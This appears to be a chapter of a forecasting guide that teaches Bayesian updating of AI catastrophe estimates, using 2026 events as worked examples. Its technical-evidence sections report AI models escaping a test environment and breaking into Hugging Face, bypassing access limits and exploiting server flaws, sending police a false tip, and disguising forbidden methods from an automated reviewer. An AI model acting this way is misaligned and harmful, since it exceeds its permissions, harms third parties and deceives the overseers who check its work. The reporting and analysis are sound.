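A forecaster who has chosen values for f, r and s will need to revise them when a law passes or a model misbehaves. Bayesian updating is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a probability.

### Updating with odds

The arithmetic is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is:

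**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

To get the likelihood ratio, the forecaster estimates how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, then divides by how probable it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose r is 20 percent, and then something happens that is three times as likely in worlds where society goes on to respond well as in worlds where it doesn't. The odds of an adequate response rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so r rises to 3/7, or about 43 percent.

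Counting worlds gives the same answer. Suppose society responds well in 200 out of 1,000 worlds, and the event happens in 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the other 800. The event then happens in 120 worlds where society responds well and 160 where it doesn't, and 120 out of 280 is 43 percent. Society responds well in 80 of the 720 worlds where the event doesn't happen, so its absence should lower r to 11 percent.

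A senator's speech about AI risk may be almost certain in a world that goes on to respond well. If such speeches are nearly as common in worlds that never respond, the likelihood ratio is close to one and the speech should hardly change r.

Evidence about AI systems usually bears on how hard alignment is, so updating the failure risk, f, means first updating the probability that alignment is hard. Suppose Nadia puts the failure risk at 90 percent if alignment is hard and 10 percent if it is easy, and thinks the two are equally likely in worlds without an adequate response, so her f is 50 percent. An experiment then produces a result that is twice as likely if alignment is hard. Her odds that it is hard go from 1:1 to 2:1, and f rises to 63 percent. More results like this could bring f close to 90 percent but never above it, because that is the risk she assigned to the hard case. She should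 also recalculate s, since catastrophe is more likely if alignment is hard, even after a good response.

### The commenter's updates in 2023

The commenter on Christiano's list lowered r because of the reaction to COVID-19 and the race between AI companies, then raised it slightly after some reactions to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause and to the *Time* article. The commenter gave no numbers, so this example uses invented ones to show how such updates combine. If r starts at 30 percent and the pandemic and the race each halve the odds, r falls to about 10 percent. If the letter and the article each multiply the odds by 1.2, r rises to 13 percent. But Yudkowsky wrote the *Time* article in response to the letter, and it appeared a week later, so the reactions to both were largely part of the same public argument. If they count as one piece of evidence, the odds are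 multiplied by 1.2 only once, and r rises to 11 percent.

Ord reviewed some of the same evidence a year later in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. He described COVID-19 as a warning shot that produced a weaker reaction than he expected. Countries united for a few months, then split along the usual political lines. Biosecurity specialists had expected governments to overspend on preparing for the next pandemic and then lose interest, but British spending was disappointing from the start and American spending was worse. In 2020 Ord had expected near misses to make the world take existential risks seriously, so the weak response counts against part of his reason for halving the total risk. The vaccines were a better sign, because several were ready within a year when experts had expected one to take at least a couple of years.

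Ord agreed with the commenter that the race was bad news, because by 2023 it involved the largest companies in the world. He found political developments much more encouraging. In the 16 months before his talk, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety, and the American and British governments each set up an AI safety institute. Most of this happened after the commenter wrote. Ord called the overall picture for AI mixed and gave no new number, explaining that he had rounded his original estimates and that none had moved very far.

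### Changing a risk and learning about it

Climate change gave Ord two examples of how an estimate of risk can fall. In the first, people reduced their emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which made the world safer. (As Hausfather and colleagues point out, part of the apparent fall comes from having started with an extreme baseline.)

The second example is climate sensitivity, which is how much the world eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. For 40 years the likely range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The United Nations' panel of climate scientists has now narrowed it to between 2.5 and 4 °C. The upper end fell because researchers learned that the worst cases were less likely than they had thought, not because anyone had made the climate less sensitive.

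Both r and f can change in either way.

| | Somebody changes it | People learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Response probability (r) | A campaign persuades doubtful senators | A poll reveals that senators were already worried |
| Failure risk (f) | Researchers invent an alignment method that companies adopt | An experiment shows that existing methods work better than people thought |

The difference matters to someone deciding what to do next, though not to a forecaster who only wants to get p(doom) right. If a campaign raised r, more campaigning may raise it further. If senators were already worried, the campaign may have achieved nothing.

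The narrower range for climate sensitivity also shows that a typical outcome can get worse while the risk falls. The middle of the range rose from 3 to 3.25 °C, but extreme warming became less likely. Similarly, researchers could learn that alignment is somewhat harder than they expected but very unlikely to be practically impossible. If most of the failure risk came from that possibility, f would fall.

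A new law can change f too if the forecaster defines failure as "present policy continues". The law becomes part of present policy, so f falls even though nobody has learned anything about alignment. Defining failure as "policy as it stood in December 2026 continues" prevents this.

### Technical evidence from 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that two models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, and the models inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They used a previously unknown software flaw to get online and look for them.

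This should raise f, because a leading AI company failed to contain its own models. One reason to keep the increase small is that the models were trying to do well on the task OpenAI had set them and showed no sign of a plan beyond it, which a takeover would seem to need.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported milder cases on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies.

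Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how one model got an error from a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to finish its calculations. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while generating example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

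These cases also point towards a higher f. They suggest that ordinary training still produces models that treat restrictions as problems to solve, and Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false tip. But Anthropic judged the harm minimal. Claude's instructions for the task in Philadelphia didn't forbid submitting forms, and the record of its work suggests it was making up example content and didn't intend to deceive anyone. The faults were also visible, and Shah expects developers to fix visible faults. Persistence would probably appear whether alignment was easy or hard, so the likelihood ratio is only a little above one.

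The most encouraging technical result came in August, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them for about half an hour at a time. They shared their results and continued for up to two days.

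On all ten faults, the agents' leading method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea every time. The comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

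This should lower f, because companies are more likely to adopt alignment methods that cost them little, with or without a law. It may lower s by more, because a slowdown gives researchers time, and they could do much more in that time with thousands of competent assistants.

The main reason for caution, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose faults that existing tests could measure. The agents would have had no such test to work with if a fault was new, rare or well hidden. Some serious faults may appear only when a model works alone for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

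The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few attempts an agent tried to disguise a forbidden method from the automated reviewer. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic warned in its share offering documents in October that misaligned models could weaken the safety research it increasingly gives them. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning adds little by itself. Even without it, the study gives a pessimist such as Harms little reason to lower his f, because he worries about faults that people can't detect and would have expected the agents to succeed on measurable ones.

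### Political evidence from 2026

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

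The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter had noticeably raised his hopes for humanity's survival, both through its impact and because it showed how much support such a letter could get. In Ord's terms, the letter may have changed r, and it was also evidence of what r already was.

However, the letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow down later and did not commit to using them. The Decoder found considerable disagreement in their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The letter is therefore better evidence that people inside the companies recognise the danger than that they would accept any particular limit.

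On 30 November Amodei went further and asked for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, which amounts to claiming a low s. He proposes five measures:

- risk assessments, including for models that a company only trains or uses internally;
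- compulsory testing and auditing;
- independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's;
- a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a more capable model helps to build the next one; and
- power to block training or use when a model's capabilities outrun its safeguards.

Forecasters should raise r somewhat when a chief executive asks for binding limits on his own company. Anthropic's actions are better evidence, because statements are easy to make. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says the company postponed training its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and will try a 14-day waiting period. A company that only wanted to look responsible would be less likely to accept a delay, though better security also protects its own property. Amodei had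 already called for a slowdown earlier in the autumn, so forecasters who updated then should respond only to what was new in November.

The reaction to the plan gives reasons to keep the increase small. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. His reply suggests that the White House would resist such a law. Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

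An earlier document casts some doubt on how much regulation Anthropic would accept. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would have needed no licence, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. The bill is a reason to lower r a little, because a company's private proposals may be better evidence of what it wants than its public ones. But it was a draft, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Under Amodei's November plan, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and states could set stricter rules than the federal ones. Anthropic may have changed its position in response to criticism, or it may always have been willing to go that far.

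Evidence from China matters most to forecasters whose standard for a good response requires an agreement between the United States and China. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Chinese leaders who feared AI would probably allow such an essay, but leaders who wanted the United States to slow down while China caught up might allow it too. The essay is therefore weaker evidence than an offer to accept inspectors.

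The November elections to Congress are probably the most important recent evidence on r in the United States. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says that the Democrats won at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, and that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing. He cites polls in which 67 percent of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent say too slowly. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, after years of largely stalled legislation.

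A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If every Democrat voted for it, it would need four Republicans, and Wiblin names three who have led efforts to act on AI. But Trump opposes binding rules and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which, even with every Democrat, would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin doubts that Congress has the votes for rules strong enough to matter, and guesses that winning those votes will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in.

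He expects smaller measures to pass sooner, such as better protection against model theft and perhaps legal protection for whistleblowers. If a good response requires at least a slowdown while AI is near human level, as he believes, passing these measures shouldn't raise r. It would lower f, because the measures make the world a little safer without meeting that standard.

### When f and r rise together

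Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of an AI company employee, Jacob Coxon, did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. If he is right, the break-in provided evidence about the technology and also changed the politics. The table uses invented numbers to show a forecaster's estimates before and after such an incident.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
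| Failure risk (f) | 60% | 70% |
| Response probability (r) | 20% | 35% |
| Residual risk (s) | 10% | 10% |
| p(doom) | 50% | 49% |

The total barely changes, from 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50 to 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.49, so anyone who saw only the totals would miss two large updates. With the 90 and 10 percent risks that Nadia gave to hard and easy alignment, the rise in f means that the forecaster thought the incident 1.8 times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. The rise in r means that they thought it more than twice as likely in worlds that go on to respond well as in worlds that don't.

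The change in f alone would have raised the total by eight points, and the change in r alone would have lowered it by seven and a half. Together they lower it by one point, because the gap between f and s has grown from 50 to 60 points, so a good response now reduces the risk by more.

The forecaster now has more reason to protect the political response. If public attention faded and r fell back to 20 percent while f stayed at 70 percent, p(doom) would be 58 percent, eight points higher than before the incident.

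The near-perfect cancellation also depends on s staying at 10 percent, which is doubtful if the incident showed that alignment is harder. The total would return to about 50 percent if s rose to 13 percent, and would reach 52.5 percent if s rose to 20 percent.

The models' behaviour in Anthropic's October report is also a reason to raise f slightly, and officials' reactions are a reason to raise r slightly. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) quotes a spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, who said that immediate disclosure of incidents was "not optional" for companies. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, similarly welcomed the publication of such reports but thought their contents revealed deep problems.

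### Keeping a record

Updates like these are easy to get wrong from memory, so a forecaster should write down the date, the values of f, r and s, and the definitions behind them. The date matters because each year without an adequate response is evidence that one won't come by the deadline, even if there is no other news. For example, say r is the chance of a treaty by the end of 2030, and a forecaster puts it at 20 percent at the end of 2026. If the treaty, should it come, is equally likely to come in each of the next four years, r should fall to 16 percent after one year without it and to 6 percent after three.

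Deciding in advance what would change each number also helps, because almost any reaction can seem reasonable after an event. A forecaster might take a bill's passage as proof that governments are starting to respond, and its defeat as proof that the public will soon be angry enough to demand a better one. Nadia could guard against this with a table like the one below, which assumes she starts with an r of 20 percent and an f of 60 percent.

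| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress requires safety tests before companies train the largest models | 15% | r = 40% | r = 16.5% |
| The US and China let inspectors into each other's data centres | 5% | r = 70% | r = 17.4% |
| A model hides a goal throughout its testing and acts on it later | 20% | f = 75% | f = 56.3% |
| Testers reliably find hidden goals that other researchers have planted in a leading model | 40% | f = 54% | f = 64% |

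In every row, the two possible values, weighted by their chances, average to her present estimate. For the first row, 0.15 × 40 plus 0.85 × 16.5 is about 20. If both outcomes would lead her to raise r, she should raise it now. The rows aren't independent, so if two of the events happen, she will have to reconsider the second change instead of simply applying both.

The same event shouldn't count twice towards the same factor, even if it is reported several times. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described them again on 9 September, along with a fourth that Anthropic's first search had missed, and IBTimes UK found all four in the October share-offering documents. A forecaster who raised f after each publication would have counted three of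 the incidents three times. All four happened in tests from the same outside partner, after a mistake left the models connected to the internet, so they aren't four independent failures of containment. The September report did contain some new and mildly reassuring evidence. Anthropic had searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

Two events can also overlap as evidence. The July letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which probably persuaded some people to sign. Suppose that, considered separately, the break-in doubles the odds of an adequate response and the letter triples them. Multiplying the odds by six would raise r from 20 percent to 60 percent, but that counts the overlap twice. The correct multiplier for the letter is how many times as likely the letter was, given the break-in, if society responds adequately as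 if it doesn't. If that multiplier is only 1.5, the two events together triple the odds, and r rises to 43 percent.
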